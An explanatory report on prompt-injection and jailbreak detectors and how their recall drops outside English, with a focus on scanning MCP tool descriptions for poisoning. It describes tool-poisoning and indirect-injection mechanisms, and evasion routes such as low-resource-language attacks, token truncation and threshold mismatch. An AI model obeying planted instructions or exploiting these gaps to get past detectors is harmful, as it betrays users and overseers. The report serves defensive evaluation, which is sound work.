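# Prompt-injection detection outside English, and what it means for scanning tool metadata

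## What do injection detectors do, and where does tool metadata come in?

A prompt injection is text placed in the data a language model reads and written to make the model follow it as an instruction. It works because the model receives its developer's rules, the user's question and a fetched web page as one run of text, called the context, and cannot reliably tell which parts to obey. An injection detector is a program that labels whether a text contains a planted instruction. Developers place detectors in front of chatbots and AI agents (language models that act through outside tools). Developers have trained and tested most detectors on English, but the models these detectors protect read many languages.

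### Injections, jailbreaks and harmful content

In a direct injection, the attacker types malicious instructions into the application. In an indirect injection, the attacker leaves them somewhere the model will later read them, such as a web page, an email or a calendar event, and the victim is an ordinary user who asked for something else. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) credits Greshake and colleagues with formalising indirect injection in 2023. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a widely used standard for agents to find and call outside tools, concede that models cannot reliably separate a user's instructions from those an attacker has embedded in the content they read.

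A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model produce content it was safety-trained to refuse. Simon Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection, objects to using the two terms interchangeably. His test for injection is whether an application has joined untrusted text to a trusted prompt. Without that, even a hostile prompt is not an injection. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, on maxime.sh, reproduces this test.

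Detector developers distinguish less strictly between jailbreaks and prompt injections. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a pair of free detectors, labels both "malicious". *MCP-Guard* (Xing, Qi and colleagues, 2025) presents 70,448 attack samples for testing defences of tool-using agents, of which 68,172 are jailbreak instructions and 326 are prompt injections in the narrow sense. A detector could score very well on these samples and still be poor at finding planted instructions.

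Detecting harmful content is a third task. An instruction to send a file to some address may contain no harmful word, and an office assistant might receive the same request from its owner several times a day. It becomes an attack when it appears in text that the model was only supposed to read. A harm classifier, which labels text as harmful or harmless by its content, has no basis for flagging it. Meta's *Model Card* for the first Prompt Guard accordingly defined an injection by commands that look "out of place". In *Prompt Guard 86M*, another card for that model, Meta recommended a stricter filter for third-party content than for user prompts, on the grounds that nobody expects prompt-like text there. That expectation fits a news article much better than a tool description, which is written to tell a model when and how to use the tool.

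### Three kinds of detector

The oldest kind of detector, which also needs the least computation, is a set of patterns that checks whether a text contains fixed words or arrangements of words. Shaikh and Montaruli built a small one for tool descriptions with three checks: command verbs followed by a tool name or web address, encoded content, and a length above 500 characters. A person can read these rules and see exactly why a text triggered them.

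A small fine-tuned classifier is a neural network trained further on examples labelled as attacks or harmless. It takes a string and returns the probability that the string is an attack. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, for example, comes with 86 million or 22 million parameters and reads at most 512 tokens (word pieces) at a time, so Meta advises developers to split longer texts into segments and scan each one. Meta trained the larger version on English and non-English attacks, and suggests the smaller one for developers who have little computing power and care only about English.

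Xing and colleagues started from E5, a model that turns text in many languages into numerical representations, and adjusted all of its weights to minimise the cross-entropy loss

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p_n$$

Here N is the number of training texts, and p is the probability that the classifier assigns to each text's correct label, "attack" or "harmless". The loss is large when the classifier is confident and wrong. This training raised accuracy on their data from 65% to 96%.

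The third kind is a general language model prompted to judge the text. In MCP-Guard, the model receives a tool description and must classify it in one word as safe, unsafe or unsure. If the answer is "unsure", the system uses the classifier's probability and treats the description as unsafe when that probability is above a cut-off, which is 0.45 in Xing and colleagues' example. How well this kind works depends heavily on the model. Used alone, GPT-4o-mini caught 97% of the attacks, while TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, caught 14%.

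MCP-Guard runs all three in sequence because they differ so much in speed. The patterns took about 2 milliseconds per text and caught 39% of attacks, the classifier took 55 milliseconds and caught 94%, and GPT-4o-mini took nearly 800 milliseconds. The classifier would probably catch a smaller share of unfamiliar attacks, since its training and test texts came from the same collection and so contained the same types of attack.

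### How a tool description reaches the model

Tool metadata is the names, descriptions and parameter notes that an agent uses to learn what a tool does and how to call it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, sets a fixed format for this metadata. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), called the protocol the de facto standard for communication among AI-driven services, so its format is the most important one for anyone building a scanner.

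Suppose an office assistant gains a weather tool. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes the parties involved. The assistant's application is the host. Inside it, a client maintains a connection to a server, which is the program, often someone else's, that offers the tool. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with its list of tools. In the official Model Context Protocol specification, each entry has a name, a description and an input schema, which sets out the parameters the tool expects and can include a written note on each one.

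The agent framework, a software library that connects the client to the model, then copies the description word for word into the model's context. When the user asks about tomorrow's weather, the model reads the question together with the loaded descriptions, picks a tool and fills in the parameters. The client sends the call to the server, and the result goes into the same context.

Nothing along this path checks what the description contains. Shaikh and Montaruli read the code of eleven frameworks, examined direct use of OpenAI's API as a twelfth case, and found no validation of descriptions in any of them. The description field has no limits on length or content, so it can hold text in any language or script. For tool names, the specification recommends no more than 128 characters, drawn from unaccented Latin letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots. An instruction in Thai or Amharic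 script would therefore normally appear in a description or a parameter note.

Tool poisoning means planting instructions for the model in a tool's metadata. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the term and classed the attack as a special form of indirect prompt injection. Users often have little chance of noticing, because many applications show them a shortened description while the model receives the full one. The attack can work even if the poisoned tool never runs. Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) point out in *MCP-DPT* that names, descriptions and schemas enter the context before any tool runs, and Invariant Labs showed that a description on one server could change how an agent used a trusted email tool on another. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests across frameworks, models and attack scenarios, 22.9% of attempts succeeded.

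A metadata scanner is an injection detector that reads tool metadata, usually when a tool is registered. Its place is between the server's reply to `tools/list` and the moment the framework copies the description into the context. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) describes an early example, which a user starts by hand. MCP-Scan reads the application's configuration files, connects to the servers named there, fetches their tool descriptions and examines them both with local checks and with models that Invariant Labs hosts. It also stores a hash, a short fingerprint of each description, because a server can change a description after the user has approved it. (An agent guard works later, judging each tool call before it goes out.)

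One scan at installation is not enough, because the Model Context Protocol allows a server's tool list to change over time. The protocol's July 2026 revision also removed the opening handshake and sessions (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so there is no fixed start of a connection at which a scanner could run. The safest approach is probably to compare hashes whenever the client fetches the list and scan whatever has changed.

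### Recall, false positives and the threshold

Most detectors of the second kind return a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score triggers an alarm. The invented counts below show how a detector might score 100 attacks and 100 harmless texts.

| Score | Attacks | Harmless texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 60 | 2 |
| 0.5 to under 0.8 | 20 | 8 |
| 0.2 to under 0.5 | 15 | 20 |
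| Under 0.2 | 5 | 70 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. With a threshold of 0.5, recall is 80% and the false-positive rate is 10%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 cuts the false-positive rate to 2% but also lowers recall to 60%.

AUROC, also written AUC, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random attack above a random harmless text, so guessing gives 0.5. The attacks and harmless texts in the table form 10,000 pairs. If each pair from the same row counts as half a win, the attacks have a total of 9,195 wins, which gives an AUROC of about 0.92.

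A detector's recall means little without its false-positive rate. In Xing and colleagues' tests, the small open model Gemma 7B, prompted to act as a judge, flagged 91% of the attacks, but its other reported figures imply that it also flagged about 95% of the harmless descriptions. Much lower rates can still be a nuisance. Shaikh and Montaruli's pattern scanner flagged 9 of 125 harmless tool descriptions (7.2%), six of which merely recommended a neighbouring tool to the model. At that rate, a company with 1,000 harmless tools would have 72 false alarms to investigate.

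AUROC has its own weakness, which is that it can hide a drop in recall from one language to another. Suppose the invented detector ranks texts in a second language exactly as well as in English but gives them all lower scores, so that a text that would have scored 0.8 now scores 0.5. The AUROC is still 0.92, but at the old threshold of 0.5, recall has dropped from 80% to 60%. The performance table in Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* card gives both AUROC and recall at a 1% false-positive rate for English, but only AUROC for multilingual text. A developer cannot work out from that table how many non-English attacks would get through.

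### Languages with little data, and mixed text

A low-resource language has little text and little labelled data available for training. The usual reference is *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which sorts about 2,500 languages into six classes. It measures unlabelled text by the number of Wikipedia pages in a language, and labelled data by the number of datasets in two large research catalogues.

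| Class | Joshi and colleagues' name | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | 222 | 1.0 billion | Bhojpuri, Cherokee |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | 19 | 300 million | Amharic, Swahili, Zulu |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Hebrew |
| 4 | The Underdogs | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean |
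| 5 | The Winners | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Spanish, Japanese |

(The count for class 3 follows from the percentages that Joshi and colleagues report.)

They describe classes 0 to 2 as having limited or no data, so it is reasonable to call languages in those classes "low-resource". About 2.3 billion people speak them. However, the scheme dates from 2020 and counts all kinds of datasets. A language can be in class 4 or 5 because of its news archives and translation corpora and still have no labelled collection of prompt injections, so the classes are at best a rough guide for detectors.

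The scheme does not cover code-mixed or romanised text. Code-mixed text switches between languages within a passage or sentence, as when a writer puts English words into Hindi. Romanised text uses Latin letters for a language normally written in another script, such as Hindi typed on an English keyboard. Both matter for tool metadata. Because the recommended alphabet for tool names is narrow, a Hindi description that refers to other tools by name will contain Latin letters, and often English words, even when its author meant to write only Hindi.

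A team choosing a detector needs to know whether its English score predicts its score in other languages. If recall is the same across languages at the same threshold, the team can choose on English scores alone. If every detector has lower recall in Amharic, for example, but they rank in the same order as in English, the English scores are still of some use. If the ranking changes too, a good English score gives a team with Amharic tool descriptions to scan no reason to prefer one detector to another.

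## Why would a detector miss in another language what it catches in English?

A large language model learns most of its languages from ordinary, unlabeled web text. A detector needs examples labeled as attacks or harmless, and most of those are in English. The model may therefore follow an instruction in Swahili even though the detector's training data included no Swahili attacks. This mismatch is most dangerous in languages that only the model handles well, because if neither can make sense of a text, the detector will miss it but the model probably won't obey it.

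Models' own safety training has shown the same weakness. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) found in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* that GPT-4 often complied in low-resource languages with harmful requests that it refused in English. They attributed this to safety training that did not extend to every language the model could use.

Later findings are more mixed. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models refused an average of 87.9% of harmful prompts in ten high-resource languages but only 43.9% in six low-resource ones, including Swahili and Amharic. Safety can also vary widely within one language. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), a Bengali benchmark, found that attacks succeeded 63.3% of the time in formal Bengali, 17 percentage points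 more often than in colloquial Bengali. But in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that 22 of the 61 commercial model configurations they tested were least safe in English.

### Patterns and tokenisers

The failure is easiest to see in pattern detectors. A rule like the one Shaikh and Montaruli used, which looks for a command verb followed by a tool name or web address, matches only the verbs on its list, so an English list will never match a command written in Thai. Translating the list only partly helps, because Turkish and Finnish verbs take many different endings, and Thai and Chinese have no spaces between words to mark where a verb starts. Rules that don't depend on vocabulary work better across languages, but not perfectly. For example, Chinese usually needs fewer characters than English for the same content, so a 500-character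 limit lets a longer message through. Anyone reading the rules can see which languages they cover, whereas a classifier returns a probability for any string, with no indication that the language is unfamiliar.

Before a classifier reads a text, a tokeniser splits it into tokens. Developers build the tokeniser's vocabulary from strings that are frequent in its training text, so a common English word is often a single token, while a word in a rarer script may be split into characters or even bytes. *GlotScript* (2023) found that GPT-4's tokeniser split the English version of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into 1,983 tokens and the Sinhala version into 20,071. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measured the tokenisation premium, the average ratio of a language's token count to that of English, on 997 sentences in each of 200 languages. Shan, a language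 of Myanmar, had a premium of 19 with the tokeniser of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

The amount of training text is only part of the reason, because script also matters. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023) found that tokenizers split low-resource languages in Latin script into fewer tokens than some better-resourced languages in other scripts. Swahili, which uses Latin letters, is probably split into fewer tokens than Amharic.

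A high token premium does the most damage when a detector reads only a fixed number of tokens. The sample code in Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, which describes a free injection classifier, cuts every text off at 512 tokens. If a tool description takes 200 tokens in English, it would take 1,000 in a language with a premium of 5, and the classifier would read only about half of it. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* found premiums of up to 5 for Telugu and Georgian, though with a different tokeniser. Splitting long texts into segments, as Meta advises, solves this problem but requires more scans.

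A low token count can be a bad sign too. Multilingual BERT, an older encoder, needs fewer than half as many tokens for Shan as for English, and T5 needs only a fifth as many for Chinese. Both tokenisers may be replacing whole stretches of unfamiliar text with a single "unknown" token, and no classifier can find an instruction in text that has been replaced this way. This is a likelier explanation than the one in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums*, which presumes that T5's vocabulary happened to include many Chinese characters.

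It is less clear that splitting a text into many pieces makes a model understand it worse. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tools for comparing tokenisers, comes with a warning that its fairness measures capture costs, not differences in ability. Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.011) between how many extra tokens a translated prompt took and how much harder it was for models to respond to safely. But they tested large commercial models, and a classifier with 86 million parameters may well be more sensitive to the splitting.

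### English encoders and English labels

The encoder is the part of a classifier that turns tokens into a numerical representation of the text. Developers usually start with one trained on a large amount of unlabelled text, then fine-tune it on labelled attacks. English can dominate the training data at either stage.

Protect AI built its classifier on DeBERTa, an English model, and fine-tuned it only on English injections. The model card reports 99.7% recall on 20,000 prompts from datasets outside the training data, but states that the classifier does not handle non-English prompts. *Semalith v1.4* (2026) describes another English-only injection classifier and predicts that both its recall and its false-positive rate will get worse in other languages. This is untested but plausible. An encoder trained on little Amharic represents harmless Amharic texts badly as well as attacks, so harmless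 texts may score higher and attacks lower.

Meta's detectors offer some evidence that a multilingual encoder helps. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* card, the larger of its two current detectors uses mDeBERTa, a multilingual version of DeBERTa, while the smaller uses an encoder with no multilingual version. Their AUROCs differ by 0.053 on multilingual text and 0.003 in English, and Meta attributes the wider multilingual gap to this difference in encoders. However, the detectors also differ in size, which could account for some of the gap. Meta made a closer comparison for the first Prompt Guard, when it tried both DeBERTa and mDeBERTa and found that the multilingual version did significantly better on its multilingual benchmark.

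A good multilingual encoder gives a sentence and its translation similar representations. A classifier that has learned to separate attacks from harmless texts in English might therefore do the same in Hindi, without any labelled Hindi examples. Developers often have to rely on this transfer because labelled attacks in other languages are scarce. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a large benchmark of injections in web pages, contains 34,457 injections in English, 1,475 in Spanish, 350 in German and none in Amharic or Bengali. The shortage also limits testing. The test portion has only one Welsh injection, so measured recall in Welsh can only be 0% or 100%.

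The clearest evidence that English labels can be the problem comes from a related task, detecting false statements in a language model's output. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) examined classifiers that do this using the model's internal signals. On questions about capital cities, classifiers trained on English labels lost more than 19% of their AUROC in German, 26% in Bengali, 29% in Hindi and 34% in Urdu. Classifiers trained on labels in each of these languages reached an AUROC of about 0.7 in all four. The signals therefore contained useful information that the classifiers had not learned to find from English labels. A lack of text cannot explain the drop in German, because a great deal of German text is available.

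Fine-tuning in English can even weaken abilities that a model already had. In *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), a language model became worse at classifying hate speech in other languages after it was tuned on English examples of harmful content.

### One threshold for every language

The last cause is the threshold. The free jailbreak classifier *prompt guard oss small* shows how developers usually set one. It subtracts its "benign" score from its "jailbreak" score and flags the prompt if the difference is above about -1.34. Its developers chose this value so that the classifier would flag at most 1% of the harmless texts in a validation set. They trained and evaluated it on nine languages, all of which use the Latin alphabet, and its model card says that its performance in other languages has not been established.

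An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a detector's scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. English attacks average 2 and harmless English texts average -2. If $\mu_A$ and $\mu_H$ are the two averages, $t$ is the threshold and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

$$\text{recall}=\Phi(\mu_A-t),\qquad \text{false-positive rate}=\Phi(\mu_H-t),\qquad \text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_H}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

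A threshold of 0.326 gives 1% false positives and about 95% recall in English. If attacks in another language score only 0.5 on average, recall at the same threshold falls to about 57%. Whether a new threshold can fix this depends on how harmless texts score in that language.

| Case | Attack average | Harmless average | Recall at 0.326 | False positives at 0.326 | AUROC | Recall with a new threshold at 1% false positives |
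|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2 | -2 | 95% | 1% | 0.998 | 95% |
| All scores drop equally | 0.5 | -3.5 | 57% | Under 0.01% | 0.998 | 95% |
| Only attack scores drop | 0.5 | -2 | 57% | 1% | 0.96 | 57% |
| Attack scores drop and harmless scores rise | 0.5 | -0.5 | 57% | 20% | 0.76 | 9% |

If all scores drop by 1.5, lowering the threshold by 1.5 restores the English false-positive rate and recall. If injection scores drop by 1.5 but harmless texts average -0.5, the distance between the two averages shrinks from 4 to 1, and changing the threshold can't restore it. AUROC falls from 0.998 to about 0.76, and the false-positive rate at the old threshold rises to about 20%. A new threshold can then restore either the English false-positive rate or the English recall, but not both. Raising it to 1.826 brings false positives back to 1% but leaves only 9% recall. Lowering it to -1.174 brings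 recall back to 95%, but the detector then flags 75% of harmless texts.

Recall at the old threshold is 57% in every non-English case, so a team that tests a detector only on translated attacks can't tell whether it needs a new threshold or a new detector. To find out, the team also needs to test the detector on harmless texts in the same language.

Real systems seem to have both problems. Aziz and colleagues averaged a model's internal activations over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, and used the difference between the averages as a scale of harmfulness. The scale, built from high-resource languages, still separated harmful from harmless prompts in low-resource ones, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on average, so thresholds set on high-resource languages often worked poorly. One or two labelled prompts of each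 kind in the new language were often enough to find a better threshold.

That is encouraging, but an AUROC of 0.85 is not especially high. If the scores were normally distributed as in the invented example, recall would be only about 19% at a 1% false-positive rate.

In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial systems the same 1,000 voice-assistant requests in each of 51 languages and asked what the user wanted. The systems returned a probability for each possible answer. They handled a request automatically if the top probability was at least 0.9 and otherwise passed it to a person. When a system answered correctly in both English and another language, the English version passed the threshold 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points more often on average. For one question about the time, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna chose the right answer in English,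 Swahili and Javanese, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30 respectively.

When Yao and colleagues set a separate threshold for each language, aiming for the same 5% error rate in all of them, the systems could still handle 17 to 19 percentage points more of the English requests than of those in the average other language. Awkward translation does not explain the gap. When native speakers wrote the requests in 16 African languages, the English translations passed the 0.9 threshold 25 to 33 percentage points more often than the originals.

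A language model prompted to judge tool descriptions, with a cut-off on its probability, works much like the systems Yao and colleagues tested, although they did not test injection detection. The consequences could be worse for a scanner that acts only on high scores, because it lets uncertain cases through, while their systems passed them to a person. Writing the judge's instructions in the language of the text may not help. When Yao and colleagues translated the question and the answer descriptions, the gap grew from 8.3 to 18.1 percentage points for gpt-6-luna and barely changed for the other two systems.

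A threshold mismatch may not fully explain a detector's misses in another language. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* reports that Llama Guard 4, a harm classifier from Meta, agreed with a calibrated judge on Bengali material no more often than chance would predict, and attributes this to a threshold mismatch. But two classifiers that rank texts in the same order and differ only in their thresholds should still agree more often than chance, so Llama Guard 4 probably also ranked the Bengali material differently from the judge.

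### Separating the language from the prompt and its translation

If a detector has lower recall on a Swahili test, the language may not be the cause. The attacks may be hard to detect in any language, or the translator may have spoiled them. Zhang and colleagues developed a way to separate these explanations. They studied whether language models refuse harmful requests, so their results apply to detectors only by analogy, but their method could also be used to test detectors.

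They used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. Their 61 configurations were 16 commercial models, most of them at several settings for randomness. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times, which gave 1.9 million responses, and GPT-5.2 judged whether each response was safe. They then fitted a formula from item response theory, which exam designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions:

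$$P(\text{safe})=\sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j+\delta_{jL})-(\beta_i+\gamma_L+\tau_{iL})]\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. Configuration $j$ has a general safety $\theta$, which $\delta$ adjusts for language $L$. Prompt $i$ has a difficulty $\beta$ in English, $\gamma$ is the difficulty that the language adds to every prompt, and $\tau$ is any remaining difficulty specific to that prompt in that language. The term $\alpha$ measures how sharply the prompt distinguishes safer configurations from less safe ones.

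In an invented example, a configuration has a safety of 2, a prompt has a difficulty of 1, $\alpha$ is 1 and $\delta$ is 0. The chance of a safe response in English is 73%. In a language that adds 0.5 to every prompt's difficulty, it is 62%. If this prompt also has a $\tau$ of 1.5 in that language, the chance falls to 27%, and most of the drop from English comes from $\tau$, which is specific to this prompt in that language.

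The formula doesn't determine how much of the extra difficulty belongs to $\gamma$ and how much to $\tau$. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked the 40 prompts that behaved most similarly across languages, called anchors, and held $\tau$ close to zero for them. For the other prompts, they assumed that most values of $\tau$ would be small but a few could be large.

$\tau$ was larger than the language's general effect for 44% of prompts in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$. Native speakers rated 945 translated prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found 40 of them poor or unintelligible. Six of the 40 were among the 50 prompts with the most extreme values of $\tau$, compared with about two expected by chance. In one, the Bengali translation turned a question about stealing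 a car into a question about warming it up. The native speakers also looked at 30 well-translated prompts with extreme values and linked 12 to cultural or conceptual differences, such as a reference to US Social Security numbers.

The configurations that were least safe in English included all 16 from Grok and all four from DeepSeek. Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok seemed safer in other languages only because it misunderstood the prompts, but correcting for this changed its unsafe response rate by less than one percentage point. The pattern also appeared in a second dataset, where 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English. The least safe language therefore depends heavily on the model family and is not always a low-resource one.

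The choice of anchors is the weakest part of the method. In a simulation where half of the prompts became harder in other languages, 60% of the chosen anchors were among the affected prompts, which is worse than picking at random. In a simulation closer to the real data, at most 27% were. If a language makes many prompts harder at once, the method may overestimate the general effect of the language and underestimate its effect on particular prompts.

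A similar study of detectors would run several of them on the same injections and the same harmless texts in every language, and have native speakers rate the translations. The ratings would matter more than one would expect from the 1% figure, because a translator can accidentally remove the instruction from an injection. If a detector then lets the text through, it is correct, but the test would still count the result as a miss.

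## How much accuracy do detectors lose on non-English and low-resource text?

The loss varies too much between detectors for a single figure to be useful. In one test on nine Southeast Asian languages, the share of harmful prompts flagged was 9 percentage points lower than in English for a guard from Meta and 30 points lower for one from OpenAI. Both guards look for harmful content rather than planted instructions, so their results are only indirect evidence about injection detectors. Tests of injection and jailbreak detectors are direct evidence, but developers have run them mostly in high-resource languages such as French and German.

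### Injection and jailbreak detectors

*GenTel-Safe* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared several detectors in English and five other languages. Its collection contains 84,812 English attacks and about as many harmless texts. The attacks are jailbreaks, goal hijacking (replacing the application's task with a different one) and prompt leaking (trying to make the model reveal its developer's instructions). Goal hijacking is the closest of these to prompt injection in the narrow sense.

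Li and colleagues used Google Translate to translate the data into Chinese, Japanese, French, Spanish and German. All five are in Joshi and colleagues' best-resourced class, so the test doesn't measure accuracy in low-resource languages. The detectors included the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard, Protect AI's classifier, a classifier called Hyperion, and GenTel-Shield, which Li and colleagues built on the multilingual encoder E5. The table gives some of the results for prompt leaking. Accuracy is the share of all texts that a detector labels correctly.

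| Detector | English recall | English accuracy | Accuracy after translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenTel-Shield | 96.4% | About 98% | 97.4% in Chinese (its best) |
| Protect AI | 82.1% | 90.9% | 95.2% in Spanish (its best) |
| Hyperion | 86.2% | 90.9% | 77.9% in Japanese |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 50.3% | 44.5% in German (its worst), 71.0% in Japanese (its best) |

The last column is hard to interpret because Li and colleagues may have used only attacks in the translated tests, as they did in some of their English ones. If so, accuracy is the same as recall, and Prompt Guard fell 29 points, from flagging every prompt-leaking attack in English to 71.0% in Japanese. If the translated tests also included harmless texts, the 71.0% should be compared with Prompt Guard's English accuracy of 50.3%, and it did about 21 points better in Japanese.

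Prompt Guard's English baseline was also very poor: it flagged nearly all the harmless texts as well as the attacks. This may be because it had an "injection" label for texts that could accidentally make a model follow instructions. Meta dropped that label from Llama Prompt Guard 2 after finding it too broad to be useful. When a detector flags almost everything in English, a change in its score in another language is weak evidence of how well it recognises attacks there.

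Hyperion scored lower in Japanese than in English, by 8 points if the figure is recall and 13 if it is accuracy. It still had the second-best score in Japanese, so Protect AI's classifier must have done even worse there. But Protect AI's classifier scored higher in Spanish than in English, even though, according to its model card, it does not handle non-English prompts. If half of the Spanish test consisted of harmless texts, an accuracy of 95.2% means that the classifier flagged at most about 10% of them, which suggests that it was not flagging attacks simply because Spanish was unfamiliar. A false-positive rate for each language would have settled whether it was.

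The comparison also included Lakera Guard, a commercial service. It did well on jailbreaks in French but less well in the other languages. On goal hijacking, it did well in Spanish and German and worst in Japanese, but its recall was only 57% even in English. These results are two years old, and Lakera may have updated its hosted service since then, so a team considering it today should test it again.

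Changing the dataset can matter more than changing the language. Li and colleagues also tested the detectors on 1,405 English jailbreaks from a different collection, mixed with 9,500 harmless instructions. Hyperion caught 49.9% of these jailbreaks, compared with 95.6% of those in their own collection, and flagged about 44% of the harmless instructions. These figures assume that Li and colleagues swapped the recall and precision columns in their results for this test, where precision is the share of flagged texts that are attacks. The accuracies they report are only consistent with the columns reversed. This 46-point drop within English is larger than any drop in the table above, so comparing an English score from one dataset with a Thai score from another can't show how much accuracy a detector loses in Thai.

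Meta's figures for Llama Prompt Guard 2 are more recent and avoid some of these problems. Meta evaluated both current versions in English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai, using a private benchmark built from datasets not used for training. Its multilingual AUROC combines the seven non-English languages, and Meta reports no recall for them. The normal distributions from the invented example in the previous section can provide a rough estimate of that recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

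| Detector | English AUROC | Reported English recall | English recall estimated from AUROC | Multilingual AUROC | Multilingual recall estimated from AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.998 | 97.5% | 96% | 0.995 | 91% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M | 0.995 | 88.7% | 91% | 0.942 | 46% |
| First Prompt Guard | 0.987 | 21.2% | 79% | 0.983 | 75% |

For the two current detectors, the English estimates are within about 2 points of the recall that Meta reports. If the method works equally well for other languages, the larger detector loses about 5 points of recall and the smaller one loses about half of its recall. But the first Prompt Guard's real recall in English was 58 points below the estimate, so the multilingual estimates could also be far off. The estimates also apply only if the developer sets a new threshold for multilingual text. With the English threshold, both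 recall and the false-positive rate could be quite different.

One language can also score far below the combined figure. If the smaller detector's 0.942 were a simple average over the seven non-English languages, six of them could be at 0.97 and the seventh at about 0.77. A team scanning Thai tool descriptions can't tell from Meta's table whether Thai is that seventh language. The model card also doesn't say who wrote or translated the non-English attacks.

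### Languages that developers have tested and languages that a detector accepts

Every classifier returns a score for any string, so in a weak sense it "supports" every language. A developer's list of supported languages is more informative, but it can mean that the developer trained the detector on those languages, tested it on them, or both. The developers of *prompt guard oss small* are unusually clear that they both trained and evaluated it on the nine languages they list (Catalan, English, French, Galician, German, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish), and they make no claim about its performance in others.

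A detector may perform poorly even in a language it was tested in. Meta tested both versions of Llama Prompt Guard 2 in the same eight languages, but the smaller one has a much lower multilingual AUROC. A buyer who saw only the list of languages would think the two were equally suitable.

Meta's language list and the one for *prompt guard oss small* together cover 11 languages. Nine use the Latin alphabet, and the other two are Hindi and Thai. Neither list includes an African language, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Arabic. A team with tool descriptions in any of these would have to test both detectors itself.

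The same caution applies to commercial services. A vendor's list of supported languages is useful evidence only if the vendor also reports recall and the false-positive rate for each language, at the threshold customers will use. Otherwise, a language may be on the list only because the service accepts text in it.

### Harm classifiers in Southeast Asian languages

Shan and Yang (2025), in *SEALGuard*, tested two sizes of Meta's Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's moderation service. They started with 29,604 English prompts and used Google Translate to translate them into Chinese, Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai, Khmer, Lao, Malay, Burmese and Tagalog. They acknowledged that translation errors could affect detection. They set aside 10% of the prompts for training and validation and tested on the remaining 266,444.

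The table shows the share of harmful prompts that each classifier flagged. The false-positive rates are calculated from the overall precision and recall in Shan and Yang's results, so they cover all ten languages together.

| Classifier | Plain harmful prompts, English | Plain harmful prompts, nine other languages | Jailbreaks, all ten languages | Harmless prompts flagged, all ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
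| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58.8% | 49.6% | 41.0% | About 3% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 45% | 45% | 45% | About 46% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 59.7% | 29.4% | 21.9% | Under 1% |

The first two columns contain the same prompts before and after translation, so comparing them gives the best estimate of the effect of language. In the other languages, the share of prompts flagged fell by 9 percentage points for the larger Llama Guard and by 30 points, or about half, for OpenAI's service. Both missed about 40% of the harmful prompts even in English.

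The jailbreak column changes the type of attack as well as the language. Llama Guard's drop from 58.8% to 41.0% is between plain harmful prompts in English and jailbreaks, some of them also in English, that Shan and Yang made from different datasets. About half of the 18-point drop already appears with plain harmful prompts. The rest could come from the jailbreak methods, the underlying requests, or a greater effect of language on jailbreaks. A separate score for English jailbreaks would help distinguish these explanations.

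The small Llama Guard flagged 45% of harmful prompts and about 46% of harmless ones, so over the whole test it did no better than flagging prompts at random. Its accuracy appears not to drop outside English, but it had very little accuracy to lose. A small gap between languages is good news only if the detector also separates attacks from harmless texts well.

The larger model's drop came despite training in several languages. *Llama Guard*, a documentation page from Mozilla.ai, describes version 3 as trained for moderation in eight languages, including English and French. At most six of those eight could be among the nine languages in Shan and Yang's test. The 49.6% average may therefore combine better results in languages Meta included in training with worse results in those it left out.

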